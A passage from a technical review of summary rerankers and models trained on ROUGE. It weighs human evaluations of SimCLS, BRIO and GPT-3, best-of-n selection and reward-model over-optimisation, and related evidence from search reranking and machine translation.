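These ratings count against the idea that choosing by predicted ROUGE makes summaries less faithful, even though the ranker tended to choose candidates with more new wording, which usually score lower on article-based metrics. The students judged only faithfulness, so the ratings could have missed a loss of readability or coverage. The ranker could also choose from candidates produced by diverse beam search, while PEGASUS's own summary came from ordinary beam search, so the candidates changed along with the selection method. Ravaut and colleagues do not specify which metrics the rated version was trained on, though it was probably ROUGE alone, as in most of their experiments.

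In one published example, SummaReranker chose a better summary than the one with the highest ROUGE-1, even though it was trained on ROUGE. The article describes footballer Angel Di Maria's new tattoo of the number seven. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-1, at 68.1, contains a garbled sentence that puts the club's shirt on his left arm instead of the tattoo. SummaReranker ranked this candidate seventh out of 15 and chose one with a ROUGE-1 of 61.7 that gets the tattoo right. This is what one would hope to see if the ranker ignores accidental overlap with a particular reference, but a single example can't show how common it is.

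### BRIO against GPT-3

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked ordinary readers a broader question. They collected 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, all from 2022, and compared three systems:

- BRIO, in its CNN/DailyMail version for the CNN articles and its XSum version for the BBC articles.
- T0, a model trained to follow instructions on many tasks, including summarising both datasets.
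- GPT-3, a general-purpose model with 175 billion parameters, which received only an instruction to summarise the article in three sentences (CNN) or one (BBC).

Three annotators per article chose the best and worst summary, and could name more than one. Goyal and colleagues gave them no definition of quality and asked them to go by what they would like to see while browsing the web. The table shows how often a majority of the three chose each system.

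| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

The ROUGE ranking was the opposite. On 500 older articles from each standard test set, BRIO's ROUGE-L was 6.7 points higher than GPT-3's for CNN, 11.1 for the Daily Mail and 20.4 for XSum. In most studies that validated ROUGE, differences that large had matched human preferences.

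This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on ROUGE, because GPT-3 is also far larger than BRIO, learned from different data and writes in a different style. Much of BRIO's lead on ROUGE-L comes from ordinary fine-tuning on the references. PEGASUS, which has that fine-tuning but no ROUGE ranking, beat GPT-3 by 3.5 points on CNN, 8.6 on the Daily Mail and 19.0 on XSum. T0 was also trained on the same references without ROUGE ranking, and readers liked it much less than BRIO on CNN articles but somewhat more on BBC articles.

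Another problem with the BBC result is that the XSum version of BRIO was trained on articles without their first sentence but tested on complete ones. It produced obviously bad output for about 30 per cent of them, such as a caption beginning "All images". Goyal and colleagues replaced these outputs by hand with a better candidate from the same search. If there was none, they deleted the article's first sentence and generated a new summary, which often introduced factual errors. Annotators who ranked BRIO worst often mentioned misleading or incorrect information, but a model trained on XSum without ROUGE ranking could well have drawn the same complaint.

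Goyal and colleagues also scored the systems with article-based metrics. Higher is better on all of these:

| Dataset and metric | PEGASUS | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: QAFactEval | 4.41 | 3.83 | 3.75 | 3.64 |
| CNN: FactCC | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CNN: DAE | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| XSum: QAFactEval | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.03 | 2.95 |
| XSum: FactCC | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
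| XSum: DAE | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

BRIO scored below PEGASUS in every row. On XSum, where BRIO was built from PEGASUS, this agrees with the small drop in faithfulness scores that other researchers measured. But GPT-3 scored lowest on CNN by two of the three metrics, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error when they read its summaries. They also noticed the metrics' bias towards copied text, so these figures add little to the case against BRIO.

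GPT-3 is long out of date, but human evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly rate models trained on other signals, such as scores from language models. These older ratings are therefore still the main human evidence on training with ROUGE.

### Counting facts from the reference

A comparison of BART with the systems built on it avoids most of the differences between BRIO and GPT-3. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, included BART, SimCLS and BRIO in RoSE, a large collection of human judgements. (Yixin Liu, the first author, was also first author of SimCLS and BRIO.)

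Their method reduces human judgement to small yes-or-no decisions. The researchers split each reference summary into atomic content units, which are short statements of a single fact. Crowd workers marked which facts appeared in each system's summary, even if the wording differed. A summary's score is the share of facts it contains. The researchers wrote about 5,600 facts for 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, or about 11 per article.

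A long summary has more room for facts, so a second version of the score includes a penalty for length:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} \times e^{\min\left(0,\; (1 - |s|/|r|)/\alpha\right)}$$

|s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and α is 2 for this dataset. A 70-word summary with a 55-word reference keeps about 87 per cent of its score.

| System | Facts included | Adjusted for length | Average words | ROUGE-1 |
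|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 38.8% | 32.3 | 71.0 | 44.04 |
| SimCLS | 40.5% | 36.0 | 62.9 | 46.46 |
| BRIO as generator | 44.0% | 37.2 | 69.6 | 47.83 |

BRIO's summaries contained 5.2 percentage points more of the facts than BART's, or a little over half a fact more per article, in slightly fewer words. The workers were looking for facts, so matching words by accident would not produce such a gain.

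SimCLS is the better test of a ranker because it only chooses among BART's candidates. It gained 1.6 points, or about one extra fact for every five or six articles, which is small enough to be chance. Its adjusted score rose by more because its summaries were eight words shorter. The references average 55 words, so SimCLS closed half the gap between BART's typical length and theirs. Length is one of the easiest features for a ranker to predict without seeing the reference, and ROUGE F1 rewards getting it right. Some of the change may also come from diverse beam search, which was used for SimCLS but not for BART's ordinary output.

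The results on XSum were similar. BRIO as a ranker included 26.4 per cent of the facts and BRIO as a generator 26.3 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for PEGASUS.

Not all of the ROUGE gain comes from including more facts. CTRLSum, a keyword-guided system, included 44.6 per cent of the CNN/DailyMail facts in summaries one word longer than BRIO's, but its ROUGE-1 was 2.1 points lower. Some of BRIO's lead over CTRLSum therefore seems to come from wording.

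### The same summaries without the reference

Counting facts from the reference assumes that the reference contains the right ones. To test how much this matters, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had workers rate summaries of 100 of the articles on a scale of 1 to 5 under three other sets of instructions. In one, workers rated how closely a summary's content matched the reference. In another, they saw the article instead of the reference and rated how well the summary covered its important information. In the third, they saw neither and rated how much they liked the summary.

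| System | Share of reference facts | Similarity to reference | Coverage of article | Liking, article unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.367 | 2.93 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| BRIO | 0.429 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| T0 | 0.295 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| GPT-3 | 0.268 | 2.74 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| References | – | – | 2.94 | 2.85 |

When human evaluators compared summaries with the reference, they rated BRIO above BART on both measures. When they compared summaries with the article, BRIO did no better than BART, scoring 3.49 to BART's 3.52. GPT-3 moved from last place in the first comparison to first place in the second.

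This is probably the most informative human comparison for BRIO, because its CNN/DailyMail version started from BART and the same pool of workers rated both. Training on the ROUGE order made the summaries more like the references in content, but raters who had not seen the references noticed neither an improvement nor a clear decline. A difference of 0.03 on a five-point scale is well within the noise for 100 articles, so the result is consistent with ROUGE rising while quality stays roughly level, though it can't exclude a small change in quality in either direction.

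The coverage ratings also have problems. Across 12 fine-tuned systems, they correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with the average length of a system's summaries. Workers who were supposed to check a summary against the article may largely have rewarded qualities they liked in general, including length. BRIO's summaries in this sample were three words shorter than BART's, which may have lowered its ratings slightly. But GPT-3's summaries were exactly as long as BART's and still scored higher, so length does not fully explain the ratings.

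A smaller analysis of four workers is consistent with this. On average, a worker's coverage ratings correlated at 0.40 with the ratings the same worker gave without the article, but at only 0.19 with other workers' coverage ratings of the same summaries.

How good ROUGE looks as a metric also depends on the question raters are asked. Across the 12 systems, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.84 with ratings of similarity to the reference and −0.21 with ratings of coverage, though with so few systems the negative figure is not reliably different from zero. A researcher who validated ROUGE against the similarity ratings alone would conclude that training on it was safe, but the coverage ratings do not support training on it.

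### Low agreement and small samples

Workers agreed much more about the facts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76) than about liking (0.35), similarity to the reference (0.27) or coverage (0.22). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

High agreement among the workers makes the fact scores repeatable, but they agree because they no longer have to decide which facts matter, which is the hardest part of the task. Whoever wrote the reference has already decided that.

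An average preference can be meaningful even when agreement between annotators is low. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, all three annotators chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30 per cent of the articles, and at least one annotator chose BRIO for more than 60 per cent of the CNN articles. If each annotator independently had a 60 per cent chance of preferring one of two systems, all three would prefer it for only 22 per cent of articles, but it would win the majority vote on 65 per cent. GPT-3's lead was statistically significant for both news sources.

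Sample size is the more practical obstacle. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimated the statistical power of human evaluations that use their fact scores, which is the probability that a study detects a real difference. For systems one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, the power was about 0.2 with 100 articles and 0.5 with 500. They found that summarisation papers typically use 50 to 100 articles, which gives a power of 0.8 only when the systems are more than five points apart.

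SummaReranker gained less than three points of ROUGE-1 F1 on CNN/DailyMail and less than one on XSum, and its human evaluation used 50 articles per dataset. The near tie on XSum is therefore to be expected whether the ranker made the summaries slightly better, slightly worse or no different.

### Reinforcement learning on ROUGE

People have seen outright damage from ROUGE when it served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had their model write two summaries of each training article. It produced one, yˢ, by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities, and the other, ŷ, by always taking the most probable word. With r for a summary's ROUGE-L score against the reference, the loss is

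$$L_{\text{rl}} = \bigl(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^{s})\bigr) \sum_{t} \log p(y^{s}_t \mid y^{s}_{<t}, x)$$

where x is the article. If the random summary scores higher than the other one, reducing the loss makes it more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. Nothing in the loss requires the text to be grammatical.

The researchers compared this training with ordinary word-by-word training and with a weighted mixture of the two. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

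| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE but lowered both human ratings, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. The summaries typically had a run of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary, about a Formula 1 race, starts normally, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", and finally into the one-word sentences "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 was 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the readable summary from word-by-word training.

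The arithmetic of F1 helps to explain the fragments. If a candidate of c words shares M of them with a reference of r words, its F1 is 2M/(c + r). Adding one more word that has a probability q of matching raises the expected score whenever

$$q > \frac{M}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When a summary's F1 is 0.40, adding any word with more than a 20 per cent chance of matching the reference raises the expected score, whether or not the word belongs to a sentence. This calculation is exact for ROUGE-1 but approximate for ROUGE-L, where the word also has to come in the right order. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

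*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) found the same result with a different generator. Training with a ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but human ratings of readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, and ratings of relevance fell from 5.82 to 5.48. Three people rated the summaries for each of 50 articles. Here too, summaries often began sensibly and then became meaningless. The decline was partly visible in the automatic scores, since ROUGE-2, which was not part of the reward, fell from 17.78 to 16.30.

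The two studies differ on how well adding word-by-word training to ROUGE training protects readability. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, the mixture had the best human ratings of all and a higher ROUGE score than word-by-word training alone. Scialom and colleagues also used a mixture, but readability collapsed. They report weighting the two losses equally for their other rewards but don't report the weight for the ROUGE reward, so it may have dominated the mixture. In a related comparison, they combined ROUGE-L with two scores based on question answering. Readability was 5.94 when all three had equal weight and 6.96 when ROUGE-L had a smaller share.

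ROUGE rewards did not have this effect when the trained component could only select text. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, used reinforcement learning to choose sentences from the article and left the rewriting to a separate network. For each of 100 articles, three people compared the system's summary with one from an earlier abstractive system, and overall they rated the new summaries higher on relevance and readability. *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) extended this approach with a reward computed on the whole summary. In a test on only 20 articles, raters found its summaries more relevant than those of Chen and Bansal's system and about equally readable. These results show that a selector trained on ROUGE can produce readable summaries when a separate network, unchanged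 by the reward, writes the sentences. They don't show that ROUGE caused the improvements, because the systems compared in each study differ in more than the reward.

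## What happens as the ranker chooses from more candidates

Most of the evidence so far compares trained systems that usually differ in several ways. A more direct test keeps the generator, the ranker and the documents the same and changes only n, the number of candidates, so any change in the results comes from stronger selection. As n grows, the ranker's top score rises or stays the same, because the best of 100 candidates scores at least as high as the best of any 16 among them. The test shows whether ROUGE and human ratings also rise.

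| Outcome as n grows | Ranker's score | ROUGE | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection works | Rises | Rises | Rise |
| ROUGE stops tracking quality | Rises | Rises | Fall |
| The ranker stops tracking ROUGE | Rises | Falls | Usually fall |

If ROUGE rises while human ratings fall, the ranker is predicting ROUGE correctly but exploiting its flaws as a proxy for quality. A more accurate ranker would reach the decline in human ratings sooner. If ROUGE falls too, the ranker has mispredicted the scores of some candidates, perhaps because they differ from those in its training data, and better training could correct this. Distinguishing the two failures requires tracking both ROUGE and human ratings.

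Researchers don't need a new pool of candidates for every n. Suppose they generate N candidates once and number them from the highest ranker score to the lowest. In a random subset of n, candidate i has the highest score with probability

$$\binom{N-i}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

In a pool of four with n = 2, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Averaging the candidates' quality with these weights gives the expected quality of a best-of-2 choice. The same quality scores therefore give the expected quality for every n up to the size of the pool.

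### How far selection moves from the generator

To compare experiments with different pool sizes, researchers often convert n into the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. As before, let u be an output's rank by the ranker's score, from 0 to 1, so that best-of-n selection makes it more probable by a factor of n u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs:

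$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84.

| Candidates | Distance | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | SimCLS and BRIO as rankers |
| 400 | 4.99 | Best result of a verifier for maths answers (2021) |
| 2,048 | 6.63 | Largest pool in a test of ROUGE with human judges (2020) |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | Largest pool in a test of reward models (2026) |
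| 60,000 | 10.00 | Largest pool in an earlier test of reward models (2022) |

The distance grows slowly, so a pool 512 times larger than BRIO's adds only about 6.2 to it. The distance measures how much selection has taken place and is the same for good and bad rankers. Always taking the alphabetically last candidate would move the system as far as choosing the best one. The formula is only approximate for SimCLS and BRIO because it assumes independent samples.

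### Selecting on ROUGE itself

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people judge summaries selected from pools of increasing size. The documents were Reddit posts, with the posters' own short summaries as references. A generator with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 candidates per post. In one version of the experiment, a program picked the candidate with the highest ROUGE score against the reference. In three others, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries picked the candidate.

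When ROUGE selected the output, human-judged quality peaked with fewer candidates and at a substantially lower level than when any of the reward models did. It also fell much faster after the peak. The generator never changed, so this decline came from selection alone. This result is the closest match to ROUGE rising while quality falls, and it shows that over-optimisation can happen even with a fixed generator.

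However, the program used the reference to compute ROUGE, whereas a ranker has to guess which candidates will score well. The published results for SimCLS and BRIO suggest a correlation of about 0.25 between the ranker's score and ROUGE. In the normal model of best-of-n, a ranker with that correlation choosing from 2,048 candidates would gain 0.25 × 3.44, or 0.86 standard deviations of ROUGE. Selecting on ROUGE itself gains about as much from a pool of three. A ranker with 16 candidates therefore optimises ROUGE far less strongly than the experiment did with its largest pools. It could still do harm in ways that don't involve ROUGE, for instance by giving high scores to stock phrases that improve neither ROUGE nor quality.

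Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each metric agreed with a human labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in a pair came from the same generator at the same settings, as a ranker's candidates do. These are the results for the generator with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Judge or metric | Agreement with a labeller |
|---|---|
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% |
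| Another labeller | 68.6% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% |
| Amount copied from the post | 58.0% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% |
| Length | 54.4% |

ROUGE did about as well as counting how much the summary copied. Under a joint normal distribution, a correlation of ρ produces agreement on a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

so 57.7 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 with one labeller's judgement. Labellers are noisy too. Their agreement with one another corresponds to a correlation of 0.55, and dividing 0.24 by the square root of 0.55 gives an estimated correlation of 0.32 between ROUGE and the quality that labellers have in common. This is close to the 0.3 assumed in the theoretical examples, although it comes from Reddit posts and could differ for news.

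How often ROUGE agrees with human labellers also depends on the generator. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the summaries came from a model trained on human preferences, ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62 per cent of the time. ROUGE seems somewhat useful for filtering out an ordinary generator's mistakes but almost useless once training has removed them, so choosing from more candidates by ROUGE would then add nothing.

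Tests on altered summaries help explain why the reward models peaked higher. The larger model preferred the original summary to a version with the people's roles reversed 97.4 per cent of the time. ROUGE-1 can't detect such a reversal when both versions contain the same words. The larger model was less reliable at detecting repetition. When one summary was a post's title and the other was the same title repeated twice, it preferred the single title only 58.4 per cent of the time. A generator that sometimes repeated itself could therefore produce candidates that the reward model overrates.

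### When a scorer loses track of its own labels

In two other early experiments, scorers failed at the task they had learned. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n selection on school maths. They fine-tuned a generator on about 7,500 problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict the label. For a new problem, the system output the solution with the highest verifier score.

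With models of 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 solutions in most experiments, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

Flaws in the labels can't explain this decline. Some training solutions were labelled correct despite faulty reasoning because their final answers were right, but the test used the same criterion. The verifier had therefore become worse at picking correct answers. The equivalent for a summary ranker would be a fall in ROUGE, which anyone with a test set of references could detect.

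Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in more detail. The "gold" scorer that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from most of those labels. Gao and colleagues then selected answers with each small model and scored the selected answers with the large one. With d for the square root of the best-of-n distance, the gold score followed the curve

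$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α sets the initial rise and β the strength of the decline. They chose this form from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that.

The decline is slow when expressed in candidates. Suppose a scorer's curve peaks at 400. The formula then gives the following shares of the maximum gain:

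| Candidates | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 16 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 400 | 100% |
| 8,192 | 93% |

The gain would not disappear entirely until the pool reached about 1.3 billion candidates. If the curve had this shape, a developer who picked a somewhat wrong n would therefore lose little. The table also shows why a scorer that fails with larger pools can do well in a test that stops at 16 candidates.

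Gao and colleagues link α to regressional failure, which slows the rise, and β mostly to extremal failure. As the scorers grew, β fell steadily, so larger scorers withstood more selection.

More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were already better before selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

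For a ranker like SimCLS, ROUGE corresponds to the gold score. The curve therefore describes how ROUGE might rise and fall as the ranker chooses from more candidates, and it has no term for the gap between ROUGE and quality. A summary ranker also has plenty of data by these standards. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, so the 287,000 training articles in CNN/DailyMail supply over 34 million comparisons, though these are far from independent because all the comparisons for an article depend on one reference summary.

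### Larger pools and newer models

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models of GPT-3's generation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and learned scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They wanted to know how much selection a given amount of training data can support.

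Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The greatest possible gain over an average answer is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the distance from the generator. The limit on the data side arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. However many candidates the generator writes, the scorer can do no better than pick the best relevant answer that it has information about.

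The limit rises very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37 per cent. The useful number of candidates grows faster. Setting K equal to the data term makes n roughly proportional to M, while the best strategy Aouad and colleagues construct implies that n grows with the square root of M. Either way, a scorer trained on few comparisons should choose from a small pool.

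To test the theory, they trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The scorers then ranked up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every scorer, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold score reached at any pool size and compared four formulas for how that peak depends on M. These are the results for the smallest scorer:

| Peak gain as a linear function of | Variance explained |
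|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly support slow growth, but for this scorer the theory's formula and a plain logarithm fit almost equally well. For the two larger scorers, the theory's formula fit significantly better than the logarithm.

The pattern also held when the labels were noisy. In one version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, with the better answer more likely to be preferred, so about a third of the labels were reversed. The peak still grew in much the same way, although the formula fitted slightly less well. ROUGE training has similar noise, because chance wording in the reference can reverse the order of two close candidates. This suggests that such noise doesn't prevent a ranker from learning, though the ranker may need more data.

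This experiment also uses a model in place of people, so it can't detect faults that the gold scorer shares with the learned ones. A large pool doesn't guarantee a decline either, since Gui and colleagues found that failures at the very top of the ranking were rare on checkable tasks. One scorer's turning point therefore doesn't reliably predict another's.

### Rerankers for search results

Search systems use a similar two-stage design. A fast retriever finds documents that might answer a query, and a slower reranker scores each one against the query and reorders the list. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) gave rerankers progressively more documents, using strong retrievers and a range of difficult tasks. Results improved at first, then gradually got worse, and beyond some point reranking could do harm. The rerankers gave some irrelevant documents very high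 scores.

This resembles over-optimisation, except that the added candidates tend to be worse. In best-of-n selection, the hundredth candidate is on average as good as the first, since both are random samples from the same generator. In search, the retriever ranked the hundredth document below 99 others, so a longer list contains a higher proportion of irrelevant documents, and the reranker may mistakenly give any of them a high score. It may also have seen few documents like them in training. Both problems can occur even when the reranker's training labels are correct.

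A reranker can fail on unfamiliar material even when the number of candidates doesn't grow. *SciRet* (2026) applied a reranker trained on web searches to scientific papers. Reranking lowered the share of relevant results in the top five from 60.0 per cent to 40.4 per cent on the smallest version of the collection and 36.8 per cent on a larger one. A reranker that does badly because it is choosing from many candidates should still help when there are few, so one that does harm from the start probably doesn't suit the material. *SciRet* suggests adapting the reranker to the field and testing it before use.

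Long inputs can also cause problems for a ranker that receives all its candidates at once, like the reranker tested in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026). Answers generally improved as the list grew from 10 documents, but the gains levelled off or reversed beyond about 30 on one set of questions and 40 on another. The paper suggests that most of the relevant documents were already on the list by then and that the very long input made the reranker less accurate. A ranker like SimCLS avoids the long input because it encodes each summary separately.

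The turning point varies widely between systems. *Public Profile Matters* (Goyal, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker that suggests papers to cite and reportedly works best with about 300 candidates on the larger datasets. Along with each paper's text, the reranker receives a number equal to 0.95 raised to the power of the paper's position in the retriever's list, which may help it handle long lists. The number is 0.95 for the first paper and about 0.006 for the hundredth, so the reranker has evidence against a low-placed paper even when its text looks like a good match. Summary rankers could use the generator's probability in the same way, although BART's probabilities are a weak guide to ROUGE.

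If too many candidates cause errors, removing some of them beforehand should help. Chen, Hou and Rui (2026) tested this in *When Rerankers Work Together*, using questions whose answers depend on evidence hidden in a long text. The system could pass at most 30 per cent of the text to the language model that answered the question. A reranker called CrossEncoder chose the sentences, either from the whole text or from a shorter list that a lightweight scorer had prepared.

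| Method of choosing sentences | Evidence kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| CrossEncoder alone | 50.7% | 21.5% |
| Lightweight scorer, then CrossEncoder | 72.5% | 28.5% |
| Lightweight scorer alone | 86.1% | 31.5% |

Shortening the list improved CrossEncoder's results considerably, but results were better still without CrossEncoder, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the lightweight scorer's better choices on this task. Shortening helps only if the method keeps the good candidates. When Chen and colleagues shortened the list with BM25, a standard method based on matching words, the final results got worse. The questions share few words with the evidence, so BM25 discards sentences that the answer needs.

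These studies are relevant to summary rankers mainly because they show how a ranker can fail on candidates unlike its training data. They provide little evidence about rankers exploiting ROUGE, because relevance labels reflect what a searcher wants more closely than word overlap reflects the quality of a summary.

### BRIO with wider beams

In the BRIO paper, Liu and colleagues tested the effect of more candidates by increasing the beam width from 4 to 100 for both BART and the BRIO generator on CNN/DailyMail. The beam width is how many of the most promising partial summaries beam search keeps at each word. A wider beam considers more candidates and usually finds summaries that the model scores more highly.

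| Beam width | BART, ROUGE-1 | BRIO, ROUGE-1 | BRIO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 | 4.15 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 | 4.54 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 | 5.12 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 | 5.44 |

BART's ROUGE scores fell steadily as the beam widened. Its probabilities are a poor guide to ROUGE, so a more thorough search for probable summaries found ones that scored worse. BRIO's scores kept rising, although a beam 25 times as wide added only 0.45 points of ROUGE-1. ROUGE-2 fell by 1.41 points for BART and rose by 0.54 for BRIO. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training made the model's probabilities a better guide to the quality of a summary.

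The result is good evidence that BRIO's ranking still tracks ROUGE over this range, but BRIO was trained on ROUGE. Its ROUGE scores would have risen in the same way if wider beams had led it to exploit ROUGE at the expense of quality. BERTScore or one of the article-based metrics would have made the test more informative, and human ratings would have been more informative still. Beam search also differs from best-of-n selection, because it compares unfinished summaries and its candidates often share most of their words.

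None of the experiments described here has people rate a ROUGE-trained ranker's choices at several pool sizes. The human evaluations of SimCLS, BRIO and SummaReranker don't vary the number of candidates. Stiennon and colleagues varied the number, but they selected candidates by ROUGE itself rather than with a trained ranker. Human ratings of a trained ranker's choices at several pool sizes would show whether the decline they found also occurs when the ranker's scores correlate only weakly with ROUGE.

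One obstacle to running this experiment is the number of comparisons it needs. With the illustrative correlation of 0.075 between the ranker's score and quality, going from 16 candidates to 100 improves quality by about 0.06 standard deviations. A perfect judge would prefer the choice from the larger pool 51.6 per cent of the time, and detecting that difference with 80 per cent power would take about 8,000 comparisons. For selection on ROUGE itself, with a correlation of 0.3, about 500 would be enough. Comparing a random candidate with the ranker's choice from 1,000 would take about 420 comparisons, again assuming a correlation of 0.075, a perfect judge and 80 per cent power. This could show whether heavy selection helps or harms overall, but finding where quality starts to fall would require ratings at pool sizes in between.

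## Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation developers were tuning systems to an automatic score long before neural summarisers existed. In 2003 Franz Josef Och described a way to tune a system so that its chosen translations scored as high as possible on BLEU, and researchers were still using the method almost twenty years later. The field's main conference, WMT, holds an annual competition in which people judge the entries, which has produced human ratings of many translations that a ranker or a metric selected.

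BLEU counts how many of a translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. It turns these counts into four shares over a whole test set and takes their geometric mean. It then lowers the score if the translations are shorter than the references, because a very short translation could otherwise score well by including only words likely to be in the reference.

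### Rankers trained on BLEU

Och's method suits a ranker with only a few adjustable numbers. *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) gives a typical example, which scores a translation y of a source sentence x as

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) + \gamma \log p(y) + \eta L$$

The first term is the generator's log-probability. The second comes from a model that translates in the opposite direction, the third measures how typical y is of text in its language, and L is the length of y. Och's method adjusts the weights one at a time to maximise the BLEU score of the chosen translations on a development set. With only three weights, such a ranker can correct a general tendency, such as choosing translations that are too short, but it can't learn that BLEU rewards particular phrases.

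A neural ranker can learn much more. Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Reranking*, drew 100 translations of each source sentence from a generator and trained a network on pairs of them. The network gives each translation an "energy" E, and the translation with the lowest energy wins. If y_h has the higher BLEU score of a pair and y_l the lower, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\,[\text{BLEU}(y_h) - \text{BLEU}(y_l)] + E(y_h) - E(y_l)\bigr)$$

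This is the contrastive ranking loss of SimCLS and BRIO, except that the margin depends on the difference in BLEU instead of the difference in rank. Two translations with nearly equal BLEU scores therefore need almost no separation, and chance wording in the reference matters less.

In *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*, Vassertail and Levy (2022) trained a ranker by fine-tuning a copy of the generator to predict the BLEU scores of the generator's translations. The ranker had no advantage over the generator, since it used no extra data and almost no extra parameters. The loss is lowest when the ranker predicts a translation's expected BLEU, which corresponds to expected ROUGE for a summary.

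| Ranker | Candidates | Ordinary output | Ranker's choice | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, German to English | 100 | 33.87 | 37.58 | 67.54 |
| The same, without access to the source | 100 | 33.87 | 35.68 | 67.54 |
| Vassertail and Levy, English to German | 5 | 28.23 | 28.51 | 32.93 |
| Vassertail and Levy, Romanian to English | 5 | 33.48 | 33.96 | 37.50 |

(All figures are BLEU scores.)

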